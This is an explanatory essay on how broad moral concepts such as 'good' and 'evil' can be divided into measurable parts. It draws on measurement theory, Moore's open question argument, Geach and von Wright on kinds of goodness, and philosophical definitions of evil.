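# Splitting Broad Moral Concepts Such as Good and Evil into Measurable Parts

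## Why broad moral words are hard to measure

People use broad evaluative concepts such as "good", "evil" and "moral" to judge many different kinds of case. A good person, for example, may be brave, honest or patient, so two researchers can use the same word and measure different things. A common response is to split the concept into narrower parts, called constituents, then define and measure each one, and sometimes add up the results. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and well-being researchers have all tried this, and they share a vocabulary that comes largely from general measurement theory in the social sciences.

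Two lines of psychology research on people most readers would call good show the problem. In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) selected people by what they had done. These "extraordinary altruists" had carried out heroic rescues, donated a kidney, part of a liver, bone marrow or stem cells, or done humanitarian aid work. Such acts are very rare and involve personal sacrifice or risk.

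According to Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others*, the psychologist Jessie Sun and her team instead asked people in the United States which personality traits matter morally. Respondents named compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability, and the team built its measure of moral character from those traits. *Are moral people happier?*, by Sun, Wu and Goodwin, combines widely accepted virtues into one score based on a person's reputation.

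Marsh's sample would include a kidney donor who forgets promises and is curt with colleagues, but that person would score low on Sun's scale. A fair, dependable colleague who has never risked anything for a stranger would score high on Sun's scale but be left out of Marsh's sample. If one team found that good people are happier than average and the other found that they are not, both could be right, because they define "good" differently. Cartwright and Runhardt (2014), in *Measurement*, describe the same problem in research on civil war. Two scholars may disagree about whether Somalia was at civil war in a given year only because they set different thresholds for the number of deaths.

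### Thin and thick concepts

Broad moral words are hard to measure partly because they describe so little. Good and wrong are thin concepts, which evaluate an act but convey almost nothing about what happened. Thick concepts, such as cruel and honest, both describe and evaluate. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of "selfish". To call an act selfish is to judge it bad in some way, but also to say that the agent gave herself a certain priority over other people.

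The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick concept" in 1985 and described the use of such concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". For example, "cruel" applies only if the world is a certain way, and when it does, people often have a reason to act, such as to stop the cruelty. On this account, thin concepts such as "good" only guide action. Moral realists, who think there are objective facts about value, object that whether "good" applies also depends on how things are, so the exact boundary between thick and thin concepts is disputed. Philosophers also disagree about whether the description in a word like "cruel" can be separated from the condemnation.

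An observer can look for selfishness by looking for acts in which a person puts herself first, but doesn't know what to look for under "bad" until someone specifies the kind of badness. Most attempts to measure a thin concept therefore start by replacing it with several thick ones, as Sun's team replaced "good" with "honest," "fair," "loyal" and other such terms.

Replacing "good" with thick words such as "honest" does not remove the evaluation. "Honest" is still a term of praise, and choosing which thick words to list is itself a moral choice. Many people reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" and "lewd" and so find the words objectionable. A questionnaire that counted chastity towards good character would be scored on a morality they reject. Societies may also differ in what they understand by courage, or lack the concept. A list that Americans endorse is some evidence of what Americans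 mean by a good person, but weaker evidence of what anyone else means.

### From a word to a number

A construct is the attribute that the makers of a test want to measure. In Sun's research the construct is moral character, and a tester must say what falls under it before writing any questions. One quick way to settle this is to define the concept by the procedure used to measure it, which is called an operational definition. The standard example is the slogan that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Such a definition is attractive because nobody can argue about whether the test measures the right thing.

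In *A Theory of Measurement*, Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) point out that operational definitions, which define a concept by the procedure used to measure it, make it hard for knowledge to accumulate. A researcher with a new procedure must first show that it gives the same values as the original one. Ordinarily, agreement between different methods is a reason to trust all of them. But if goodness is defined as a high score on one questionnaire, then a study of kidney donors has no bearing on goodness, and the questionnaire could never be mistaken about anyone.

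Psychiatry has a similar problem. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which psychiatrists in North America use to diagnose patients, defines each disorder by a list of criteria. For many disorders, a patient must meet a certain number of the criteria, none of which is necessary by itself. The lists are supposed to help clinicians agree with one another. Bradburn and colleagues report that they help researchers less, presumably because the same diagnosis may have quite different causes in different people, which makes it hard to model the disorder or find a treatment with a large effect. A checklist for evil or good character could likewise group people whose traits have different causes.

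Bradburn and colleagues divide the work of measurement into three steps:

1. Characterisation: say what the concept is, and which features belong to it and which do not.
2. Representation: choose a format that suits the concept, such as a yes-or-no category, a ranking, a numerical scale or a table.
3. Procedures: write the rules by which someone assigns a value to an actual case.

The civil-war example illustrates all three. According to Cartwright and Runhardt, the most common characterisation requires that the fighting be internal, that the national government take part, that both sides use an appreciable amount of force, and that deaths pass some threshold. Many scholars represent a case as 1 if it meets these conditions and 0 if it doesn't. The procedures then raise questions that the definition left open, such as whether a civilian who dies because the fighting has wrecked the water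 supply counts as a war death, or whether a person must be armed at the moment of death to count as a combatant. Answering them often requires researchers to go back and change the definition.

The three steps also have to fit one another, and researchers must show that they do. A mercury thermometer, for example, represents temperature by the height of a column. To justify this, a physicist must show that a scale with equal intervals suits temperature and, separately, that mercury expands evenly as it warms. Moral research usually uses a questionnaire in place of the mercury. Someone who measures honesty with self-reports needs a reason to think that dishonest people will admit their dishonesty.

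### Pinpoint concepts and cluster concepts

How much can go wrong at the first step depends on the concept. A pinpoint concept refers to one specific feature, such as age, or to an exact function of specific features, such as a mortality rate. The cases of a cluster concept resemble one another without all sharing one feature, just as members of a family may look alike without all having the same nose or chin. The sociologist and philosopher Otto Neurath called such concepts *Ballungen*, after the German word for a sprawling urban area with no clear edge, and Bradburn and colleagues keep the name "Ballung concept". Whether a feature counts as part of such a concept can depend on the user's purpose.

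According to Bradburn and colleagues, concepts with normative implications, such as health, poverty and human welfare, tend to be of this kind. "Good person" seems to be another. The kidney donor, the incorruptible clerk and the patient nurse each share something with the others, but it is hard to name one thing that all three have.

Still, a rough everyday idea need not be a cluster concept. Temperature began as a rough idea, and physicists refined it until it was exact. A concept can also be social in origin and still be precise. Being a stepmother depends entirely on social relations, yet there is no vagueness about who is one. It is therefore an open question whether some broad moral words have a hidden core that research could find. Max Weber argued that social scientists cannot drop an untidy concept and study a neater one, as physicists can. For example, studying a neater substitute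 for poverty would not answer people's questions about poverty.

Bradburn and colleagues find three common ways to represent a cluster concept.

One approach is to keep a single precise feature of a broad concept and measure only that. Scholars who used a broad definition of civil war found a small correlation with ethnic diversity at some thresholds and none at others. The political scientist Nicholas Sambanis then defined a narrower category, ethnic civil war, in which communities fight over their power relationship with the state. Cartwright and Runhardt report evidence that diversity does raise the risk of this kind of war. The broad category had hidden the effect by mixing ethnic wars with other kinds. Marsh's group has taken the same approach to goodness by studying only help that requires a sacrifice from the helper. The drawback is that a finding under one definition can't simply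 be applied to another. For example, epidemiologists use "race" to mean something like regional heritage, while geneticists use it to mean patterns in the genome.

A **profile** gives each constituent its own score and does not combine them. One well-known rating of American hospitals has separate measures for structure (such as nurses per bed), process (estimated from the hospital's reputation among specialists) and outcomes (such as death and infection rates). A profile keeps far more of the original concept than a single feature does, but profiles are awkward to compare, because one hospital ranks above another only if it leads on every measure. Bradburn and colleagues do not consider this a defect of the measure. They think that among a large group of European countries with mixed results on different indicators, there is no fact about which population is healthier.

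One way to compare cases on a broad concept is to build a composite score, a single number that weights and combines the scores of several constituents. The Apgar score for newborn babies gives equal weight to breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds up their marks to a total between 0 and 10, so any two babies can be compared. Sun's measure of moral character is also a composite. The drawback is that the weights are often hard to justify and easy to overlook.

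Two medical cases show how much can be lost in a single score. The Hamilton scale for depression has 17 questions. It allows up to four points for suicidality, up to four for fidgeting and up to six for insomnia. A patient who has attempted suicide may therefore score the same on these items as a somewhat fidgety patient who sleeps a little badly and has no thought of suicide, and a drug that merely sedates could appear to relieve depression. In a large British trial of blood-sugar control for diabetes, a composite of bad outcomes fell by 12 percent. Most of the fall came from fewer referrals for laser treatment of the retina, while the number of patients who lost vision did not change significantly. Bradburn and colleagues raise a more basic concern that merging a cluster into one number creates a new concept, and that its makers should explain what the concept is for.

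### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements agree. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) lists three kinds of agreement, which are agreement across occasions, across editions of a test, and across raters who score the same responses. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of guidance from the American Educational Research Association, treats scoring differences between qualified raters as a source of error.

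According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work for the testing profession, no single definition of a repeated measurement suits every purpose, and the investigator chooses which conditions may vary. In studies of moral character, this choice can affect whether disagreement between raters counts as error. Suppose a woman rates herself as very fair and her friends rate her as somewhat unfair. If a researcher treats both ratings as measurements of the same thing, the gap between them is error. In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson treat the gap as information. They separate what a person and her acquaintances agree on (shared moral character) from her own distinctive view of herself (moral identity) and the acquaintances' distinctive view of her (moral reputation).

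Agreement among raters also doesn't show that they are measuring the right thing. A panel that judged kindness by how often people smile could agree almost perfectly and still not measure kindness. Validity is the extent to which a score reflects the attribute it is meant to measure, though specialists disagree about how to define it more precisely.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in temperature move the mercury. Under this definition, a test is either valid or not, regardless of its users' purpose. To establish validity, researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the answer rather than how the scores correlate with other things.

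The rival view, which owes much to the psychologist Samuel Messick, is that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Each use therefore needs its own evidence. A moral-character score might have good support as a tool for studying happiness across thousands of people and almost none as a tool for deciding whom to hire.

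The two views can lead to different conclusions about tests of broad moral concepts. If goodness is a cluster with no single attribute behind it, a test of goodness as a whole fails the first causal condition, however carefully worded its questions are, though a test of kindness alone might pass. Under Messick's approach, the overall score could still be defensible for some limited purpose. The causal view seems to guard better against self-deception here, because under it researchers must say what produces the scores. Messick's approach is closer to the reason people want such scores, which is nearly always to use them for something.

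An earlier paper by the same three psychologists makes the choice look less forced than either camp might like. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003), in *Validity and Truth*, ask what would make the sentence "IQ scores measure intelligence" true, and show that the answer changes with the theory of measurement:

- If measurement must preserve every observed relation between people in the numbers, the sentence is false, because two people with different patterns of answers can get the same total.
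- If intelligence simply is the score that a person would get on average on that test, the sentence is true by definition, and so is the matching sentence for every other test. Each test then has a construct of its own.
- If intelligence is an unobserved variable behind the answers, the sentence is true when expected scores rise with that variable and, once it is held fixed, depend on nothing else.

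Neither logic nor data picks the winner, so the choice is partly normative or pragmatic. They report that this conclusion surprised them.

### Causes and summaries

A reflective model assumes that one unobserved attribute causes the scores on all the items, where an item is a single question or criterion. If sociability is such an attribute, it leads a person to enjoy parties, start conversations and have a full calendar, so answers to questions about these three things should correlate across people. Each item is a replaceable symptom of the attribute. Dropping the question about parties makes the measure a little less precise, but it still measures sociability.

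In a formative model, the overall attribute is only a summary of its parts. The usual example is socio-economic status, which researchers measure by combining income, education and occupation into one index. When a woman gets a raise, her status rises because her income has risen, not the other way round. The parts need not be correlated, so a badly paid scholar and a rich builder who left school at sixteen may have the same status. Nor are the parts replaceable, because removing income would change what the index means.

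Correlations alone will not always show which model is right, because the models differ in the direction of causation. Income and education tend to go together, for example, even though status is a summary of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that anyone who uses a reflective model consistently has to believe that the attribute exists. They also point out that the usual models compare people with one another. Such models may support the claim that differences in an attribute cause differences in scores across a population, but they don't show that the attribute acts as a cause within any one person.

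Applied to goodness, the reflective model makes the strong empirical assumption that something in people makes them honest, kind and fair together, and that having more of it increases all three. The formative model assumes much less. It allows a kind person who lies and an honest person who is cruel to have the same total, and it leaves the choice of parts to whoever builds the index. A formative total also cannot be valid in the causal sense, because it is calculated from the scores and so cannot have caused them.

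### A worked example

Suppose that being a good person consists only of being honest and kind, and that a researcher has scored three people on each trait from 0 to 10. The last two columns show weighted averages of these scores.

| Person | Honesty | Kindness | Equal weights | Honesty 60%, kindness 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

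A researcher who measures only honesty ranks A first, B second and C third, while one who measures only kindness puts B ahead of A and leaves C last. Both rankings are complete, but each ignores half of what "good" was supposed to cover.

The profile keeps both columns. A and B both beat C on honesty and kindness, so C comes last no matter how much either virtue matters. The ranking is only partial, however, because A and B each lead on one virtue and the profile does not rank one above the other.

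To order A and B, somebody has to supply a weight. Let *w* be the share that goes to honesty, which leaves 1 − *w* for kindness. A leads by 3 points on honesty and B leads by 4 points on kindness, so A comes out ahead only if

3*w* > 4(1 − *w*), which gives 7*w* > 4, or *w* > 4/7.

That is about 57 percent. B ranks first under equal weights, but A ranks first if honesty gets 60 percent of the weight, even though what they have done is the same in both cases.

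The result of equal weighting depends on the units, so it isn't a neutral choice. If the researcher had scored kindness from 0 to 5, A's 3 would become 1.5 and B's 7 would become 3.5. A would then win with an equally weighted average of 4.75 to B's 4.25. Small errors can also change the result. Two raters could easily differ by one point on the original kindness scale, and one more point for A would lower the threshold from 4/7 to 1/2, so that equal weights produce a tie.

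Better data would settle how honest A is and how kind B is, but the weight given to honesty relative to kindness is a value judgment. A researcher who publishes the full ranking has made that judgment, whether or not they say so. Some philosophers doubt that virtues share any common unit for comparing them, and a researcher who agrees has a reason to publish only the profile, without a ranking.

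## Can "good" be defined or divided?

The worked example assumed that being a good person consists only of being honest and kind. In *Principia Ethica*, the British philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) argued that no such list could define "good", because goodness is simple, meaning that it has no parts.

Moore thought that goodness, like yellow but unlike a horse, could not be explained by describing its parts. A horse has four legs, a heart and a liver in a certain arrangement, and a person could think about horses perfectly well by thinking of those parts. A speaker can even describe a chimera to someone who has never heard of one, because lionesses, goats and snakes are familiar and the speaker can explain how to join them. A physicist can say what kind of light makes people see yellow, but that light isn't what they see, and nobody would have looked for it if people hadn't noticed the colour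 first.

He had a particular kind of definition in mind, and he separated it from two others:

- A stipulation announces how one speaker is going to use a word.
- A report of usage says what most speakers mean by the word.
- An analysis says what parts make up the thing itself and how they fit together.

Moore denied that "good" can be analyzed into simpler parts, but he accepted that anyone can stipulate a meaning for the word and that dictionaries can report how people use it.

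Moore also thought it reasonable to ask what else good things have in common. All yellow things send a certain kind of light to the eye, and all good things might likewise share some further property. The mistake, which he named the naturalistic fallacy, is to define goodness as that further property. When he surveyed good things himself, he found a mixed collection, with personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty at the top. He concluded that good things share no other property that belongs only to them. His account resembles a cluster concept but differs in that all good things share one feature, goodness itself.

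Moore did define virtue, roughly as a disposition to perform actions that generally have good results. Honesty and kindness could both qualify. But the definition contains the word "good", so a tester who used it would still have to judge which results are good.

### The open question argument

Moore tested his view on a definition he considered one of the more plausible, that to be good is to be what we desire to desire. If a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't, and also wishes he wanted to exercise, the definition counts exercise as good and smoking as not good. According to Pigden's *Desiring to Desire*, Moore took this definition from Bertrand Russell, who proposed it in 1897 in a paper to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge. David Lewis revived a version of it in 1989.

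The argument, which follows Pigden's reconstruction here, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means "what we desire to desire".
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection. Anyone who understood the question "Is what we desire to desire good?" would therefore see that the answer is yes, as with "Are bachelors unmarried?"
3. But people can understand the question perfectly well and still doubt the answer. The question is open.
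4. So "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire".
5. The same test defeats every other definition of "good" in terms of natural properties, such as pleasure, or metaphysical ones, such as obedience to God.
6. The meaning of a word like "good" is the property it stands for. Since "good" differs in meaning from all these other expressions, goodness is a different property from all of them.

Moore also supported the third step by considering someone who asks whether it is good to desire to desire wealth. If the definition were correct, that person would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire wealth, and nobody has anything so complicated in mind.

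The fifth step generalises from a few cases, and each run of the argument deals with only one definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives the natural reply that the generalisation gains support each time a leading definition fails, especially if it fails because of a general gap between moral and non-moral terms.

Pigden finds a second, older argument in the same book. Some followers of the theory of evolution told people to prefer the more evolved because it is better, but also held that "better" means "more evolved". Together, these claims amount to "the more evolved is the more evolved", which gives nobody a reason to prefer it. This argument does not apply to Russell's definition, because Russell wanted to explain why goodness motivates people and was not recommending anything. In *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, Prior similarly concluded that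 Moore had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists but had not disproved naturalism, the view that goodness is a natural property.

### How well the argument holds up

William Frankena, in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), accused Moore of assuming what he had to prove. Someone who defines good as pleasure thinks the question "Is pleasure good?" is closed, whether or not people notice that it is, and Moore's assertion that it is open gives that person no reason to reconsider.

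The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* describes a version of the argument that avoids the charge. It starts from the premise that such questions seem open to competent speakers, which a naturalist can accept. It then claims that they seem open because they are. The argument now depends on whether this is the best explanation, and there are others. Non-cognitivists such as A. J. Ayer hold that calling something good expresses approval of it rather than describing it. On their view, the question seems open because a person can know that something is pleasant without having decided to approve of it. J. L. Mackie thought that people use moral words to try to refer to special properties that don't exist. Either view would explain why definitions of "good" fail, and both deny that the property Moore believed in exists.

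A second objection is to the assumption that competent speakers can always tell when two expressions mean the same thing. If they can, nobody can learn anything from a correct analysis of a concept. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. Moore, who spent much of his career analysing concepts, never solved it. The usual solution is to accept that people can use a concept without fully understanding it, just as they follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. In that case, "good" might have a correct definition that nobody has recognised yet.

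W. D. Ross and others have replied that a correct analysis stops seeming doubtful once people fully understand it. A child may be surprised to learn that a circle consists of all the points in a plane at the same distance from a centre, but afterwards she can't seriously wonder whether such a figure is a circle. By contrast, even someone who is convinced that only pleasure is good can see how another person might dispute it.

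Pigden prefers a weaker version of the argument, in which it is evidence against a definition, though not proof, if some competent speakers find it clear that a thing could fit the definition without being good. Lewis, who defines good in terms of what people would desire to desire under ideal conditions, asked for a detailed case in which such desires went wrong. Pigden finds one in science fiction, where human beings are so destructive that their extinction would be good for the universe as a whole. Even ideal human beings would want humanity to survive, and they would not want to lose this desire. The example works as long as the idea that extinction would be good does not contradict itself, whether or not anyone believes it.

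The last step of Moore's argument, which infers that two properties are different because the words for them differ in meaning, has held up worst. Water is H2O, yet people talked about water before anyone knew this, and a person can still sensibly ask whether a sample of H2O is water. The Cornell realists Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon think that goodness could be identical to some natural property in the same way.

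Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, trace the Cornell realists' view of "good" to the causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection to its use. Boyd's version holds that "good" refers to the natural property that regulates how people use the word, so that what they say about goodness tends over time to become roughly true of that property. Brink suggested that the property has to do with what helps human beings survive and flourish. If the Cornell realists are right, research could discover what goodness is, even though reflecting on the word would not reveal it.

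The best-known objection to this proposal is a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts an earlier one by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a distant planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. The planet's inhabitants use "water" to mean XYZ, so they don't contradict anyone on Earth when they say that water is not H2O. In the moral version, the property that regulates "good" on Earth fits a theory that judges acts by their consequences, while the property that regulates "good" on the other planet fits a theory on which some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) restates this version with Martians.

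Boyd's account implies that the two populations are talking about different things and therefore don't disagree. But if they met, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about who was right. So "good" doesn't seem to work like "water". Horgan and Timmons treat this intuition as evidence about meaning that other evidence could in principle outweigh. They add that the problem may arise on Earth too. Putnam thought public schools and welfare spending were legitimate, while his Harvard colleague Robert Nozick thought they were morally impermissible. If different standards regulate their use of moral words, Boyd's theory implies that they were talking past each other.

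Pekka Väyrynen reports in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that many philosophers consider the Moral Twin Earth objection fatal to any theory it applies to, though he tries to answer it. The wider debate is also unresolved. McPherson (2015) writes in *Open question argument* that Moore's most influential defenders now stress the role of moral concepts in deciding what to do, which naturalists find hard to explain.

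The argument fails to prove that goodness is a simple property outside the natural world, because it depends on two doubtful assumptions about meaning. It is much more useful for testing proposed definitions one at a time.

### Good knives, good burglars and good people

Other philosophers thought the search for a single definition rested on a mistake about grammar. In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach compared a red car with a good car. If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together we know that it is a red car. But we couldn't find out that it is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car, because we have to know what sort of thing it is before we can judge whether it is good.

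Geach called "red" a predicative adjective and "good" an attributive one. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is not a big animal. He concluded that something can only be good or bad as a thing of some kind, so when a sentence leaves out the noun, the context has to supply it.

This would explain why nobody has found one trait that all good things share. A good knife and a good stomach have different traits, but Geach denied that "good" is therefore ambiguous. He compared it with "the square of". No single multiplier squares every number, since 2 has to be doubled and 3 has to be tripled, but "the square of" still has one meaning, and naming the number fixes the answer. In the same way, the noun after "good" fixes what the thing must be like to be good. Geach thought that calling something a good knife or a good burglar describes it, whatever the speaker's tastes, so someone can call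 a man a good burglar without praising him.

Anyone who knows that a hygrometer measures humidity has some idea of what a good one does. Morality is harder because it concerns good human beings, and it is much less clear what a human being is for. Geach admitted that the step from "man" to "good man" was much harder than the step from "knife" to "good knife". He thought that philosophers could manage it, but he did not try to in that paper. He did explain why people cannot dismiss the question of what makes human action good. They can ignore advice about good tennis strokes by not playing tennis, but they cannot avoid choosing how to act.

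The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright went further in dividing up goodness. His book *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), which came from lectures he gave at the University of St Andrews in 1960, surveyed the different uses of "good" as groundwork for ethics. The table lists five of his main forms of goodness, and the last column adds a measurement that would suit each example.

| Form of goodness | Example | Suitable measurement |
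|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | a good knife | how cleanly it cuts |
| Technical | a good chess player | results against other players |
| Medical | good eyesight | the smallest letters the person can read |
| Utilitarian | rain that is good for the crops | the size of the harvest |
| Hedonic | a good dinner | how much the diners enjoy it |

Each of these measurements is easy to understand, and there is no obvious reason to add them together. The table leaves out moral goodness. Lassi Jakola notes that von Wright treated "the good of a being", meaning its welfare, separately from the other forms of goodness. Von Wright's thinking about morality centred on whether an act promotes or protects a being's welfare. A researcher who followed him would therefore need an account of welfare before measuring the moral value of acts, and theories of well-being disagree about what welfare is.

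The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a similar view in 1997 and 2008. She argued that everything good is good in some way, such as good at chess, good for the crops or good to look at. A noun doesn't have to supply the way, so her claim covers phrases that fit awkwardly into Geach's scheme. Both philosophers used the point against consequentialism, the theory that people should bring about the best outcome they can. If an outcome can be good only for someone or in some respect, then the phrase "the best outcome" is incomplete.

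### Is anything simply good?

Moore's ethics depends on the idea that things can be good without qualification. He tested whether something was good in itself by asking whether a universe containing only that thing would be good. He also argued that a person who calls something "my own good" must mean either that it is good absolutely or that it is not good at all.

Defenders of unqualified goodness can accept most of what Geach observed. His examples show that the standard for "good" often depends on a noun, but not that it always does. For example, a nerve gas may be an excellent weapon, and people who call it a terrible thing aren't complaining about how well it works. Geach could reply that they mean using it is a bad act, and Thomson could reply that they mean it is bad for its victims.

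Comparisons of outcomes are harder to explain away. Suppose a government can afford only one of two health programmes, one good for children and the other for the old. A minister who knows whom each would benefit, and by how much, can still ask which result would be better. Geach said it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, as opposed to good for Caesar or a bad act by his killers. But it seems meaningful for a historian to ask whether it would have been better, taking everyone into account, if Caesar had lived.

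Geach and Thomson could answer that the minister is really asking what a just or kind person would choose. Their opponents would say that the kind person chooses one programme because its result is better. The two sides would then disagree about whether the goodness of outcomes explains good choices or the other way round, which facts about adjectives can't settle.

On balance, the unqualified question seems intelligible, but it is of little help for measurement. The minister has to weigh benefits to children against benefits to the old, much as the researcher in the worked example had to weigh honesty against kindness, and no instrument can measure the answer.

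### Defining "good" for a single study

A researcher can avoid Moore's open question argument by stipulating what "good" means in her study. She might define a good person as someone whose acquaintances rate them at least 6 out of 10 for both honesty and kindness. The argument does not apply to this definition because she is not claiming to say what goodness is.

A stipulated definition of "good" causes a problem when a researcher reports her results. If she defines "good" by a set of ratings and finds that good people are happier, she has found that people with those ratings are happier. Her data don't show whether those people are good in the ordinary sense. She can check her paper by replacing "good" with the stipulated definition throughout, including in the title. Any claim that no longer follows was relying on the ordinary meaning of the word.

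She could instead ask the public which traits make a person good, as Sun's team did with moral traits. Her definition would then be closer to ordinary speech, but it would be what Moore called a report of usage. He mocked moral teachers who would, in effect, tell people to act in a certain way because most speakers use a certain word for such conduct.

The older of Moore's two arguments matters when a study leads to advice. Suppose a school adopts a programme because it makes children better, where "better" means scoring higher on the researcher's scale. The school has said only that the programme raises scores. To justify the programme, it needs a separate reason to want higher scores, for example that children who score higher bully their classmates less.

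A researcher can use Pigden's weaker version of the open question argument to improve her definition of a good person before she collects any data. She can look for someone who fits the definition but whom competent speakers would hesitate to call good. An honest, kind man who stays silent out of fear while the police take away his neighbours is probably an example. This example suggests that the definition is missing courage, or perhaps justice. After she adds the missing trait, she can look for another counterexample, and she may never run out of them.

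Geach and Thomson offer researchers a simpler remedy, which is to specify what someone is good as, or whom something is good for. Acquaintances' ratings of honesty and kindness are fairly direct evidence about who is a good friend or a good colleague. A kidney donation is good for the patient who receives it, and doctors can measure how much it helps. Researchers who limit themselves to such claims don't have to decide whether a good colleague is also a good person.

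## What philosophers and ordinary people put into "evil"

The word "evil" has a wide sense and a narrow one. The wide sense covers anything bad, including toothaches, hurricanes and harmless lies. Theologians who ask why a good God allows evil usually use the word this way. In the narrow sense, only the worst acts and the worst people are evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) explains that the narrow sense applies only to moral agents and what they do, because calling something evil in this sense condemns it morally.

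Formosa's *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity* distinguishes two ideas within the wide sense of "evil". People who call gambling an evil probably mean that it is wrong, while people who call an earthquake an evil mean only that it is bad. Formosa warns that philosophers who confuse these ideas with the narrow sense talk past each other. Marcus Singer made a similar distinction in *Concept of Evil* (2004), rejecting the common definition of evil as the antithesis of good as too general.

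Immanuel Kant treated evil as a simple lack of goodness. He thought that anyone whose will is not fully good has an evil will, and that the worst kind of will puts self-interest ahead of morality. A merchant who tells the truth only to protect his reputation has such a will, and so does a sadistic torturer, so under his theory they are equally evil. Most recent philosophers reject this. Since the 1980s, partly in response to Hannah Arendt's writing about the Holocaust, several have tried to state exactly what an act needs to be evil.

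### The proposed constituents

Nearly everyone agrees that an evil act must at least be wrong. The main candidates for what else it needs are severe harm, culpability, a certain kind of motive, and pleasure in the harm. Philosophers choose different combinations:

| Philosopher | What makes an act evil |
|---|---|
| Claudia Card | It is a culpable wrong that produces foreseeable, intolerable harm |
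| Luke Russell | It is an extreme and culpable wrong |
| Todd Calder | The agent wants someone to suffer significant harm for the sake of an unworthy goal |
| Hillel Steiner | It is wrong and the agent enjoys doing it |
| Eve Garrard | The agent is blind to overwhelming reasons against doing it |

Card outlined her account to UW–Madison (2001), where she taught, before publishing it as a book. She held that harm separates evils from ordinary wrongs, and that the wrongdoer may be merely negligent, reckless or indifferent. She called harm intolerable when it is so bad that the victim no longer finds life worth living. Her examples were being denied basic needs such as clean water, sleep, shelter and relationships with other people. She left motives out of her definition of evil because she wanted her theory to help victims rather than explain perpetrators.

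In a later book, Card replaced "culpable" with "inexcusable", a change that the review of *Confronting Evils* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls limited but significant. Her definition is practical to apply because each condition can be checked separately. *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?* (Beit-Arie, 2024) goes through the three conditions in turn and concludes that human-caused climate change is an evil. It would hardly count as one under a theory that required malice or pleasure in harm, since few people burn fuel to hurt anyone.

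Philosophers also have to decide how bad the harm must be. John Kekes asks whether it stops someone from functioning as a full agent. Formosa counts any harm that kills a person or seriously damages her ability to run her own life, though he allows that other harms, such as great cruelty to an infant, may qualify too. To show that rape normally does such damage, he cites a 1992 study in which close to half of the women who had been raped had post-traumatic stress disorder. We can learn more from this kind of research about harm than about the other constituents of evil, because psychiatrists can record a victim's symptoms but nobody can observe a motive directly.

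### The bomber, the onlooker and the official

Suppose a man tries to set off a bomb in a room full of innocent people, but the police stop him. Nobody suffers, so on Card's definition he has not done anything evil, though many people would say he has. Calder, who also thinks that evil acts must cause or allow harm, replies that the attempt reveals an evil character and that people mistake this for an evil act. Others require only a suitable connection between the act and serious harm. Formosa, for example, considers what an act would normally do to a victim, so torture is still evil when the victim is extraordinarily resilient.

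Scoring such acts by the damage they cause gives the bomber a zero, because the police acted quickly. To score them by what the person was trying to do, someone has to estimate the damage the bomb would have done and judge how sure the bomber was that it would work.

The sadistic onlooker causes no harm. Alex enjoys watching Carol suffer terribly, but he did not cause her suffering, and she doesn't know he is there. Some philosophers think Alex does something evil by taking pleasure in her suffering. Calder's reply to the bomber case could also be made here, and it seems more convincing because Alex has barely acted. But pleasure can mislead even as evidence about character. A man who finds other people's pain thrilling, and is horrified by this, deserves pity more than condemnation.

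Steiner's theory defines evil acts as wrong acts that the agent enjoys, which is both too broad and too narrow. It counts a white lie as evil if the person enjoys telling it. It also excludes the acts of a serial killer who tortures his victims without enjoying it, though he is surely an evildoer.

The indifferent official is a harder case for theories based on pleasure or malice. Arendt reported on the 1961 trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi camps. She found no monstrous motives in him and put his crimes down to "sheer thoughtlessness". Her description of Eichmann is controversial, but whether or not it fits him, an official who sends thousands of people to their deaths because it is his job, without hating them or enjoying it, has done something evil if anyone has.

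Card's definition easily covers the official. Calder's covers him if his goal was unworthy, which Calder tests by comparing the outcome in which he is promoted and the victims die with the one in which he is not promoted and they live. The second is plainly better, so the promotion was an unworthy goal. Calder's definition also includes wanting a state of affairs that could not exist without the harm, so it allows for an official who only wanted an empty district and never wanted anyone to die.

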